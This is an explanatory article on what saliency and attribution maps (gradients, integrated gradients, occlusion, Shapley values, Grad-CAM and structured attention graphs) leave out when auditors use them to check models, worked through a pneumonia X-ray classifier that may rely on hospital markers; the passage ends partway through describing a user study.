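# What saliency and activation maps leave out when people use them to audit AI models

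## What saliency maps are and what an audit asks of them

A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an input contributed most to one output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier it is usually a heatmap laid over the image, red where the contribution is large and blue where it is small. For a text classifier, such as one that flags abusive posts for a moderator, it is the text with some words shaded darker than others. Researchers developed these maps because a neural network's calculation involves far too many numbers for anyone to read directly, and doctors, developers and auditors now use them to check whether a model bases its output on the right things. (Vision scientists use the same term for a prediction of where people's eyes will go first, which is a different subject.)

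A saliency map is easy to read because it leaves out most of what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language models, that any explanation loses information by definition because it approximates the model's reasoning. This becomes a problem when an auditor needs the missing information.

### From pixels to a score

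A network that estimates from a chest X-ray whether the patient has pneumonia receives the image as a grid of brightness values, often 224 by 224, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units. A unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for X-rays, a channel is a set of units that apply the same weights at every position, so its activations form a grid, called an activation map. The map has high values wherever the image contains the pattern that the channel responds to.

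These grids get coarser from layer to layer. In DenseNet-121, a convolutional network common in X-ray research, the last layer holds 1,024 activation maps of 7 by 7 positions. The network averages each map to a single number and takes a weighted sum of these averages. That sum is the logit, the raw score for "pneumonia", which a final function turns into a probability between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts all the weights until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of X-rays. This procedure doesn't specify which features of the image the network should use, so the network can learn to use any pattern that goes with the label.

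An attribution is a score given to each part of the input for its contribution to one output, normally the logit. Draw the attribution scores as a picture and you have a saliency map. Methods for computing them fall into five families, which differ in what they count as a contribution:

- **Gradient** maps give, for each pixel, the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel changed slightly.
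- **Path** methods, of which Integrated Gradients is the best known, add up such rates over a series of images leading from a baseline to the real input. The baseline is an input that stands for "this part is absent", often a black image.
- **Removal** methods cover or replace parts of the image and record what happens to the output. LIME fits a simple linear model to the results of many such removals, and SHAP divides the output among the parts by a rule from cooperative game theory.
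- **Class activation** maps (CAMs) are weighted sums of a late layer's activation maps, stretched back to the size of the image. Grad-CAM takes the weights from gradients.
- **Attention** maps come from transformers, networks in which each image patch or word draws on the others with varying weights. The map displays those weights. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed to several studies that doubt whether the weights reflect how the model reaches its output.

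Two of these methods can therefore give quite different pictures of the same network on the same X-ray without either containing a mistake.

### From finding objects to auditing models

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced the gradient map for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel in one backward pass, then kept the largest magnitude across the colour channels to get one number per pixel. They expected the highest-scoring pixels to coincide with the object, and they used boxes derived from their maps to enter an object-locating contest. Their method, which was trained without location labels, had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with them. The removal family began with *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which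 Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed.

Zhou and colleagues introduced the class activation map in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) and described it as showing the image regions that the network uses to identify a category. So from early on the maps served two purposes, locating the object and showing what the network uses. One map can do both when the network uses the object, but an auditor mostly cares about cases where the network uses something else.

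CAM required a particular arrangement of the network's last layers. Grad-CAM, published in 2017, removed that restriction and became widely used in medicine, although *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* notes that it can perform poorly on small features. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* counted 305 studies that explained a model after training it; 163 used visual maps, and another 111 used feature-relevance methods such as SHAP and LIME. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method. But *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found an explanation method in only 47 of 127 studies, 31 of which used Grad-CAM.

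Auditors have used attributions outside imaging too. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* reports audits across several medical centres in which SHAP revealed sex-specific biases in algorithms that triage patients for sepsis. It also describes keeping the attributions in audit logs so that staff can trace odd decisions later. A content moderation team might similarly use shaded words to see whether a filter flags a post for its insult or for mentioning a minority group.

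### The X-ray classifier and the hospital marker

The pneumonia network is a good test case because such a network can score well without recognising much pneumonia. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the two-hospital test.

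Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the pneumonia rates. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network seems to have relied more on the hospital when the hospital better predicted the label. A separate network, trained only to name the hospital, correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from either institution. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side.

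Suppose an auditor receives a pneumonia classifier that was trained on pooled X-rays like these and performs well on the developer's test set. Each hospital has its own style of marker, and the classifier may be using the marker instead of signs of disease. The auditor has the model, some X-rays and software that draws saliency maps.

### Four questions for one picture

**Does the model use a spurious cue?** A spurious cue, such as the marker, is a feature that goes with the label in the data but that the model should not rely on. A map would have to give the marker high scores whenever it moves the logit and low scores whenever it does not. Otherwise, the auditor could not tell from the scores whether the model uses the marker. The cue must also be confined to part of the image, as the marker is. A scanner's contrast or a hospital's image compression affects the whole image. When Zech and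 colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 subregions, their network for identifying hospitals could recognize the NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 subregions, on average.

Even when a cue has a location in the image, a map is only part of the evidence that a model relies on it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that maps of COVID-19 classifiers frequently highlighted the side markers. They then swapped the markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays, which changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The swap is stronger evidence that the classifiers relied on the markers, though without the maps the researchers might not have known to test them.

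**Is this decision wrong?** The auditor, or a radiologist at work, has one X-ray and no correct answer to compare with. The map would have to look different when the model is wrong, and that difference would have to provide information that the model's confidence doesn't. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes the usual assumption that a reader will notice when the map highlights the wrong place, but its test across three sites gave this little support. A weaker version of the assumption may still hold. For skin-lesion classifiers, *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (Young, Booth and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a map clearly off the lesion could warn the reader to ignore the prediction, but that a map on the lesion does not yet justify trusting it.

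To check whether a model treats groups differently, an auditor would need maps for many comparable patients from each group and a way to compare them, because each map describes only one input. The comparison is easier for tables of patient data than for images. A blood pressure column means the same thing for every patient, so its attributions can be averaged by sex, but a given pixel may fall on a rib in one X-ray and on the heart in the next. Differences between the groups' maps would not prove unequal treatment, and similar maps can accompany unequal error rates, which the auditor can measure without any map.

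**What does an internal feature respond to?** The output to explain is now the activation of one unit or channel inside the network. Suppose one of the 1,024 final channels is active at the marker. It might respond to metal, to the letter R, or to any bright shape on a dark background, and a single activation map cannot show which. The auditor would need pictures covering the whole range of inputs that activate the channel, weakly as well as strongly.

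### Faithful and plausible maps

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model responds to. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what a person expects the model to use. If the pneumonia classifier relies on the marker and the map is brightest there, the map is faithful but implausible. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), written by US Food and Drug Administration researchers in their own name, describes a nearly identical case, in which a map that highlights patient information in the background scores low on plausibility but may correctly reflect a flawed classifier. A localisation score, which measures how much a map overlaps a region that people have annotated, would rate such a map close to zero, even though it is the most useful one for the auditor.

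The framework of Lago and colleagues nonetheless checks plausibility first and tests only the methods that do well on it for faithfulness (which they call fidelity). That order may suit a product meant for clinicians, but in a search for faults it risks rejecting a method because its map showed the marker.

The opposite combination does more harm, because a map centred on the lungs reassures people even if the network ignores the lungs. Testing whether users make better decisions with the maps doesn't solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's computation. They conclude that neither people's opinion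 of a map nor their performance with it measures faithfulness, and that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Researchers still have no direct measure of faithfulness, so they rely on substitute tests with differing assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Where the information goes missing

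Some information is lost in **computing the map**. The last layer of DenseNet-121 produces 1,024 activations at each of 49 positions, about 50,000 numbers, and a class activation map reduces them to 49. One number per position cannot show, for example, whether two regions mattered only in combination. Jacovi and Goldberg list among the assumptions behind heatmaps that parts of the input contribute independently. The map also depends on the method used. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* applied two methods to the same network. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The finer gradient maps highlighted similar regions, but also heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations on the X-ray, which may be signs that the network used shortcuts.

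**Drawing the map** removes more information. Zech and colleagues subtracted the average score from their single-image heatmaps so that only the most influential regions stood out. They explain this step and had a good reason for it, because so many regions contributed that the token would otherwise have been hard to see. But someone who looks only at the picture sees one bright corner and can't tell that most of the image helped identify the hospital. The colours can also cover the image itself. In one of Young and colleagues' images, the Grad-CAM overlay covered almost the entire skin lesion.

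The rest is lost in **reading the map**, when the reviewer, who draws a conclusion from it, uses it to answer a question it was not computed for. For example, the heatmaps of Zech and colleagues that highlight the corner with the token come from the network trained to name the hospital. A reviewer could easily mistake them for proof that a pneumonia classifier used the token. The claim that the pneumonia networks exploited the hospital is an inference from their test scores, and it remains unknown how much of this depended on the token.

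## Computing a map: what is lost when a response becomes one number per location

To draw a map for the pneumonia classifier, an auditor needs a rule that turns the network's response to one X-ray into a score for every pixel or patch. Let x be the X-ray, xᵢ the brightness of pixel i (from 0 for black to 1 for white) and f(x) the pneumonia logit. The common rules measure different things, and the auditor must make choices within each that determine what the map can show.

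### Four rules for scoring a pixel

The plain gradient is the quickest to compute:

gradientᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

The software runs the X-ray forward through the network to get the logit, then works backward through the layers with the chain rule to get the derivative for every pixel at once. Simonyan and colleagues justified using these derivatives to measure importance by starting from a linear model. If the logit were a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would measure how much each pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it very close to any one image, and that function's weights are the gradient.

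The gradient is the rate at which the logit would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, not the amount the pixel contributed. For example, if the hospital marker were a single pixel, the logit might rise by 3 points as the marker's brightness increased from 0 to 0.3, and then stay level. On an X-ray where the marker has a brightness of 0.9, the gradient would be 0, even though the logit would be 3 points lower if that pixel were black.

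Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients partly to deal with this. They required that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero score. They also required that two networks with the same output on every possible input get the same scores. With x′ as the baseline, their rule is:

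IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In practice, the software makes a series of images that fade from the baseline to the X-ray, computes the gradient at each one, and multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its total change. For the marker above, with a black baseline, the gradient is 10 over the first third of the series and 0 after that. The average is 3.33, and multiplying by 0.9 gives the missing 3 points. The scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

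*Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) interprets the score as the network's cumulative sensitivity to a pixel along the line from baseline to input. That line runs through half-faded images that no scanner would produce, and the network's behaviour on them counts as much toward the score as its behaviour near the real X-ray.

Occlusion needs no gradients:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with patch i replaced)

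The auditor covers one patch, runs the network again, records the drop in the logit, and moves on to the next patch. A 7 by 7 grid takes 49 extra runs. Each score is the effect of one particular replacement while the rest of the image stays the same. It doesn't measure how much the patch would matter if other patches were missing too, and the scores need not add up to any particular total.

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on cooperative games. They require a value function v(S), the logit when only the parts in the set S are present. The score of part i, out of d parts in total, is:

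φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words: reveal the parts one by one, note how much the logit changes when part i appears, and average over all possible orders. Suppose the logit is 0 with both the marker and the lungs hidden, 2 with only the marker visible, 1 with only the lungs visible, and 4 with both. The marker adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its score is 2.5. The lungs score 1.5, and the total is 4, as completeness requires. Occlusion would give the marker 3 and the lungs 2. One point of the logit appears only when both are visible, and occlusion counts it twice, while the Shapley rule splits it.

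With 49 patches there are about 563 trillion sets to evaluate, so the software has to approximate. LIME hides random sets of parts and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. It reports the linear model's coefficients as scores, so the scores describe that model, which may fit the network badly. KernelSHAP, one of the SHAP methods, also fits a linear model, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

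### What a high score leaves open

Whichever rule the auditor picks, the score for a location doesn't show which property of that location mattered. *Signal or noise*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in the trace of a heartbeat. The network might be responding to the bump's height, its shape or its distance from an earlier part of the trace. Similarly, a high score at the marker could come from the letter, the metal or the position.

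That study also trained networks on the same data from different random starting points. All the networks performed well, but their maps correlated at only 0.52 on average. The maps could still be correct, since networks with similar accuracy may compute their outputs differently. But an auditor can't assume that a model's map will still apply after the model is retrained.

A part of the image can also get a high score without having any statistical connection with pneumonia. Suppose the brightness of the lungs depends on both pneumonia and the X-ray exposure, while the brightness of an empty corner depends on exposure alone. A network that subtracts the corner's brightness from the lungs' gets a cleaner measure of pneumonia. The corner is unrelated to pneumonia, but it gets a score because it affects the logit. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, and *Explainable AI needs formalization*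 lists gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. The scores correctly describe the network, but a coloured corner doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut.

### Which output to explain

The first choice is easy when a network has a single pneumonia logit. That logit already compares pneumonia with no pneumonia, because it equals the logarithm of the odds of pneumonia. Other X-ray networks assign each image one of several diagnoses and have a logit for each, so the auditor must decide whether to explain one logit or the difference between two.

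A map of one logit can differ completely from a map of the difference between two logits. Suppose the marker adds 2 points to both the pneumonia logit and the heart failure logit. A map of the pneumonia logit shows the marker as important. A map of the difference gives it a score of 0, which is right if the question is why the network chose pneumonia over heart failure, since the marker favoured neither. A shadow that adds 1 point to pneumonia and takes 1 point from heart failure scores 1 on the pneumonia map and 2 on the difference map. For gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the difference map equals one logit's map minus the other's, as long as the maps keep their signs.

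*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies the idea to visual concepts extracted automatically from a network. It explains the margin between the logits of two classes, and it separates concepts that affect both logits alike, concepts that affect only one, and concepts that raise one and lower the other. The margin alone can't separate these, because a contribution of 2 to the margin can come from changes of +2 and 0 in the two logits or from changes of +1 and −1.

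Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) turned the distinction into a taxonomy in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. A map can be pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and it can concern a single class or a group of classes ("why dog?"). They argue that users often have a comparison in mind, while most methods and most tests of methods are pointwise. To make a contrastive map, they run an existing method on class A's score minus class B's. For a group, they add up the scores of its classes.

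Subtracting the sum of the other classes' scores can make a feature common to all the classes look like strong evidence against the one being explained. If the scores are logits, as in the worked example with two classes, a feature that adds 1 point to each of ten kinds of car gets 1 − 9 = −8 in a map of "why sports car and not the other nine?" Subtracting the average of the other nine scores would give 0.

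All four metrics are computed the same way. The software ranks the pixels by their score on the map, blacks out the top 10%, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and records the class probabilities at each step. Each metric is the area under the resulting curve.

| Metric | Question behind the map | Quantity recorded as pixels disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why class B rather than class A? | Probability of A minus probability of B |
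| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why sports car and not other cars? | Half the sum of the drop for sports car and the average rise for the other cars |
| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why car? | Average drop over the classes in the group |
| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why car and not truck? | Half the sum of the average drop for cars and the average rise for trucks |

Elisha and colleagues used these metrics to compare methods on four networks and three collections of photographs. The Iterated Integrated Attributions method came first on all four metrics on every network and collection. On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet-50 network, it had a CCS of 25.07, against 22.64 for Grad-CAM and 13.48 for integrated gradients. Three of the four authors helped develop the winning method, so the ranking would be more convincing if another group reproduced it.

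The paper also reports higher scores on PGS and CGS than on CCS and CGC, and concludes that group-level explanations are easier to get right than class-level ones. The numbers may not support this, because the formulas aren't on a common scale. For example, CCS doesn't subtract the lead A had before any pixels were removed, while the other three measure changes from the starting point. The result tables also compare contrastive maps only with each other, so they don't show how much worse an ordinary map would do on a contrastive question. The paper emphasizes users, but its metrics don't involve people. The taxonomy is still useful to an auditor, who can at least write next to each map which question it answers.

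### Which baseline stands for "absent"

The formula for integrated gradients contains the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is a pixel's value in the X-ray minus its value in the baseline. If the two values are equal, the pixel's score is 0, however strongly the network responds to it.

Suppose one hospital's marker is a black letter on a light plate, again treated as one pixel, and it contributes 3 × (1 − xᵢ) to the logit, so that black adds 3 points and white adds nothing. The gradient is −3 everywhere, so the score is (0 − 0) × (−3) = 0 with a black baseline and (0 − 1) × (−3) = +3 with a white one. Completeness holds in both cases. The black baseline gives 0 because a fully black image also has a black pixel at that spot and gets the same 3 points, so for this network it doesn't represent "no marker". *Local Path Integration for Attribution* reports the same problem on photographs, where integrated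 gradients with a black baseline underestimates the importance of darker pixels.

Auditors should also check which colour a pixel value of zero represents in the software. Many implementations use an image of zeros as the baseline, but developers often subtract the average training image from each input, as Simonyan and colleagues did. Zero then represents an average grey, so mid-grey tissue, rather than the black letter, receives no credit.

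Other baselines introduce different problems. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) replaces the fade from black with a path from a blurred image to a sharp one, so the auditor no longer has to pick a colour. But a blurred X-ray keeps its overall brightness, so the map would show little sign of a network recognising a hospital by the exposure of its X-rays. Averaging over many real images as baselines avoids favouring one colour, though *Local Path Integration for Attribution* finds that a method of this kind overestimates the background. *GANMEX* uses a generative network to supply a baseline for comparing one class against another, and criticises earlier work for treating the choice of baseline as an afterthought.

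Occlusion and Shapley values have the same difficulty, because both need something to fill the space left by the hidden part. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe two main options for Shapley values in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The marginal option fills the space with values from a reference set, regardless of what surrounds it, which can put one patient's ribs next to another patient's heart. The conditional option averages over values that are likely given the visible parts. The two options give the same result only when the features are independent of each other.

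The conditional option could make the map miss the marker, though it sounds more sensible. Zech and colleagues found that a network could recognise the NIH from most small regions of an X-ray. So if the auditor hides the marker and fills the gap with whatever is likely given the rest of the image, the filling will probably be the same hospital's marker, because the rest of the image identifies the hospital. The logit barely changes, and the marker gets little credit even if the network relies on it entirely. Other regions, which the network may ignore, get credit because they predict the marker. The marginal option is usually better for finding out what the network responds to, despite its odd images. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that authors should report these choices with the map.

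### Adding up the channels

A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Attribution methods score each of these numbers, so someone has to reduce the scores to one per location before drawing the map.

If a pixel's three channels contribute +3, −2 and −1, their sum is 0 and the map shows the pixel as unused. The sum of their absolute values is 6, which may make it the brightest pixel on the map. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, which here is 3.

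Whether to add the three channel values with their signs or as absolute values depends on how the pixel can change. An X-ray is grey, and developers often copy the same grey value into all three channels to suit a network designed for colour photographs, so the channels always change together. If the gradients for red, green and blue are 3, −2 and −1, making the pixel brighter changes the logit by 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. The signed sum is therefore correct, and the absolute sum of 6 is misleading. In a photograph of a skin lesion, red can change without green and blue. A shift towards red would raise the logit, and the signed sum of 0 hides this response, which the auditor may care about. For a word, the signed sum gives the net contribution of the whole embedding, but a word with no net contribution may still have large positive and negative parts that cancel.

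Summing the scores across channels preserves completeness, so the auditor can compare the total with the change in the logit. Taking absolute values or averaging breaks this check. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* notes this problem with averaging and therefore sums its Shapley values over each signal. When storage allows, the safest choice is to keep the separate channel scores and map both their sum and the sum of their absolute values. A pixel that is dark on one map and bright on the other needs a closer look.

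### Keeping or dropping the sign

Even with a single channel, many maps show only the size of the score, and others set negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM normally does. Both practices can mislead someone looking for a shortcut. In the data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was common at Mount Sinai and rare at the NIH, so a network that had learned to read the markers could raise the pneumonia logit when it detected a Mount Sinai marker and lower it for an NIH marker. On an NIH X-ray, a map of positive scores would leave the marker blank. A map of absolute values would highlight it, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the marker had raised the logit. Elisha and colleagues keep the negative values in their contrastive version of Grad-CAM because a negative score there is evidence for the other class.

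The meaning of a sign also depends on the rule used to compute the map, so two correct maps can give the same pixel opposite colours. The black letter in the example above had a gradient of −3, because brightening it would lower the logit. Its integrated-gradients score against a white baseline was +3, because its blackness had raised the logit.

### Support, opposition and instability in one score

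A signed score is still a single number, though the response it summarizes may have risen and fallen. *DECAF* (You, 2026), a preprint, describes a method for distinguishing three kinds of response that have the same size. The method needs a pair of inputs that differ in one factor, such as an X-ray with the marker and the same X-ray without it. The software starts both from the same uninformative image, such as a heavy blur, and reveals them in matching stages. At each stage, it subtracts the model's output for one input from its output for the other.

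The software uses the difference between the two fully revealed inputs as its reference. If that difference exceeds a small threshold, earlier responses in the same direction count as evidence (E) and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction (C). If the difference is negligible, all earlier responses count as fragility (F). E + C + F exactly equals the ordinary magnitude. For example, if the marker ends up raising the logit by 2 points, a response of +1 halfway through is evidence and −1 is contradiction, although an absolute score would be the same for both.

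One test of this used 72 image classifiers and photographs in which only the background changed. In 96.4% of 8,289 comparisons between cases of nearly equal magnitude, the largest of the three components matched a behaviour that the model independently showed. Magnitude alone matched in 35.0%, but it is a weak baseline because it gives no reason to prefer one of three answers over another. Across all cases, grouped into narrow bands of magnitude, the advantage was smaller, with an average AUC of 0.677 against 0.517 for magnitude.

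For an auditor, You's more useful result is that revealing the images patch by patch, instead of sharpening them as a whole, raised the total response by almost 80% but hardly changed evidence. Contradiction grew by about 1.8 times and fragility more than fourfold. The magnitude alone would have suggested that the models relied far more on the background, when only the procedure had changed. Rankings of models by magnitude also correlated weakly between the two procedures, at 0.17 and 0.26 on two kinds of background change, whereas rankings by evidence correlated at 0.86 and 0.77.

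The plain difference between the two finished images, however, was better than evidence at detecting whether a model relies on the background, with an AUC of 0.960 against 0.930. You points out that this is expected, because the test defined reliance by that kind of change. The extra components mainly help detect sensitivity that doesn't show in the finished pair. They depend on the chosen pair, path and threshold, and they don't identify the cause of a response.

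### What complete and linear scores cannot tell an auditor

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) proves that two of the most popular mathematical properties of attribution methods, completeness and linearity, don't guarantee that an auditor can draw safe conclusions. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score comes from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

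The theorem concerns someone who sees the scores for one input and wants to infer how the model behaves when a feature changes near that input. It assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input.

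A small example shows why the inference fails. The marker has brightness 0.8, the baseline is black, and three models treat the marker as follows:

- In model A, the marker's part of the logit rises steadily from 0 at black to 2 at brightness 0.8, and keeps rising.
- In model B, it climbs to 3 at brightness 0.5, falls to 2 at 0.8, and keeps falling.
- In model C, it reaches 2 at brightness 0.4 and stays there.

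Completeness and linearity force the same score of +2 in all three models, because the score depends only on each model's values at the input and the baseline. Yet brightening the marker slightly raises the logit in A, lowers it in B and does nothing in C, so a rule that uses only the +2 can't distinguish the models. Bilodeau and colleagues state this as a limit on testing for some local behaviour from such scores. In the worst case, the test's sensitivity (the share of models with the behaviour that it flags) and specificity (the share without it that it clears) add up to at most 1. Flagging 30% of models at random gives a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which also add up to 1.

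A positive score does not necessarily mean that the feature generally increases the model's output, although this reading is common and appears in the surgical study mentioned above. In model B, the marker has a positive score, but more of it lowers the output. It is safe to conclude only that the marker's value accounts for 2 points compared with the baseline, under the method's way of dividing credit.

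The theorem is about what follows when an attribution method satisfies both completeness and linearity, which are compatible. Sarpong and Commey, for example, overstate it when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and does distinguish models A, B and C for very small changes. It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that scores mislead for every trained network, although Bilodeau and colleagues also report experiments in which the inferences were close to chance.

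They propose defining the question exactly, then testing the model directly by evaluating it many times on altered inputs. One of their examples is a watermark on an X-ray. For the hospital marker, the auditor would specify which changes count, such as removing it, dimming it or replacing it with the other hospital's marker, and record the logit for each. The number of evaluations grows quickly when many features can vary together. An auditor who treats the whole marker as one feature needs far fewer evaluations but has to suspect the marker first. A saliency map may raise that suspicion.

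## Checking combinations and arrangement of regions

Suppose a map of the pneumonia classifier is bright in two places, at the hospital marker and at a hazy patch in one lung. The classifier may report pneumonia only when both are present, or either may be enough. If either is enough, it will also report pneumonia in healthy patients whose X-rays carry that marker. One score per region often can't show an auditor which is true.

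### "And" and "or" on the same map

Call the marker A and the haze B. Let the output be 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, with an empty baseline that gives 0. The X-ray contains both regions, and three different rules fit it:

| Rule the model follows | Output with only A | Output with only B | Output with both | Shapley scores of A, B | Occlusion scores of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
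| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Half a point for each | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

The second region to appear adds the whole point under "and", while the first adds it under "or". Each region comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets a Shapley score of ½ in both cases. Integrated gradients also fails to distinguish "and" from "or". If a and b are the brightnesses of the two regions, a smooth model can compute "and" as ab and "or" as a + b − ab. Along the path from baseline to input, the gradient for a rises from 0 to 1 under "and" and falls from 1 to 0 under "or", so it averages ½ in both.

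Occlusion separates "and" from "or", but its scores are ambiguous in other ways. Under "or", both regions score 0, just as they would if the model ignored them, so the map doesn't reveal a marker that is enough to trigger a diagnosis. Under "and", both regions score 1, just as they would if the model added a full point for each. The auditor can tell these last two cases apart by hiding both regions together. If the output drops by 1 although the two scores add up to 2, the regions work in combination.

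### Arrangement leaves no trace

One model might report a finding only if region A is to the left of region B, while another needs both regions but accepts any order. On an image with A on the left, both models output 1, and both output 0 if either region is missing. Shapley values and occlusion use only these outputs, so they produce the same maps for both models. Integrated gradients fades the regions without moving them, so it can't distinguish the models either if they respond to fading in the same way. Swapping A and B does distinguish them, because the first model then outputs 0 while the second still outputs 1.

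Some chest X-ray findings depend on the position of one structure relative to another. For example, the tip of a breathing tube should lie above the point where the windpipe divides. A map that highlights the tip and the dividing point doesn't show whether the network compares their positions or just detects both.

### Searching for regions that are enough

One way to tell "and" from "or" is to list the smallest regions that are enough by themselves to produce the model's prediction. If the model needs both A and B, the list has one region, made of A and B together. If either is enough, the list has two, A alone and B alone.

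Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for these minimal sufficient regions in ImageNet's 50,000 labelled validation photographs, using the convolutional network VGG. They divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. A region counted as sufficient if the network, shown only that region, was at least 90% as confident as it was when shown the full photograph. It counted as minimal if no smaller part of it passed this test.

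There are far too many sets of patches to test them all, so a beam search guided by an ordinary saliency map selects which ones to test. The widest version starts with the map's 15 highest-scoring patches as its first regions. At each step, it makes 15 candidates from each region by adding one of the 15 highest-scoring patches not yet in it. It runs the network on all 225 candidates and keeps the 15 with the highest confidence, continuing until regions pass the 90% mark. A simpler search tests combinations of only the ten highest-scoring patches.

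In 80% of the photographs, beam search found a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, about a fifth of the area. With Grad-CAM and with I-GOS, which optimises a mask over the image, 10 patches were enough in only about 50% of the photographs. So the brightest patches on a map are not always the most effective combination.

The counts support the paper's title less than one might expect. When regions could not share any patches, the widest search found only one sufficient region in 79% of photographs and two in 15%. The narrower searches found only one in 84% and 87%. When two regions could share one patch, the widest search found only one in 59%. Shitole and colleagues emphasize averages of about two regions without overlap and five with it, but these averages don't fit their percentages. Without overlap, the percentages imply an average of about 1.2, but they report 1.87. A later review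 by the same group, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), gives the share of images with more than one region as about 30% when one patch may overlap, which agrees with the percentages. The true share of images with more than one region may be higher, because a beam search can miss regions.

An auditor needs to find the images that have several sufficient regions, even if they are a minority. If the marker and the lung haze can each produce a pneumonia diagnosis, the auditor may notice only the haze on a map.

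### Structured attention graphs

A list of overlapping regions is hard to read, so Shitole and colleagues arranged the regions in a structured attention graph. The top row shows up to three minimal sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each region branches into versions with one patch deleted, then two, and so on, each shown with the network's confidence. The software stops extending a branch when confidence falls below 40%. The regions in the top row are alternatives ("or"), and a region needs any patch whose deletion causes a large drop in confidence ("and").

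VGG classified a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart. Its confidence was above 83% when a coastal fence and the fence's reflection were both visible, and 52% when only the fence was visible. The reflection alone was not enough for that classification. A heatmap could have highlighted both regions, but it could not have shown that the reflection helped only when the fence was also visible.

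A user study then tested whether people could use structured attention graphs to predict the network's behaviour, a task known as forward simulation. The 60 participants, all engineering students, were split into three groups. One group received structured attention graphs, another I-GOS maps and the third Grad-CAM maps. Each participant answered questions about 10 photographs. In each question, they saw two versions of a photograph with different parts covered and predicted which one the network would more confidently assign to the original class. They answered once without an explanation and again with one.

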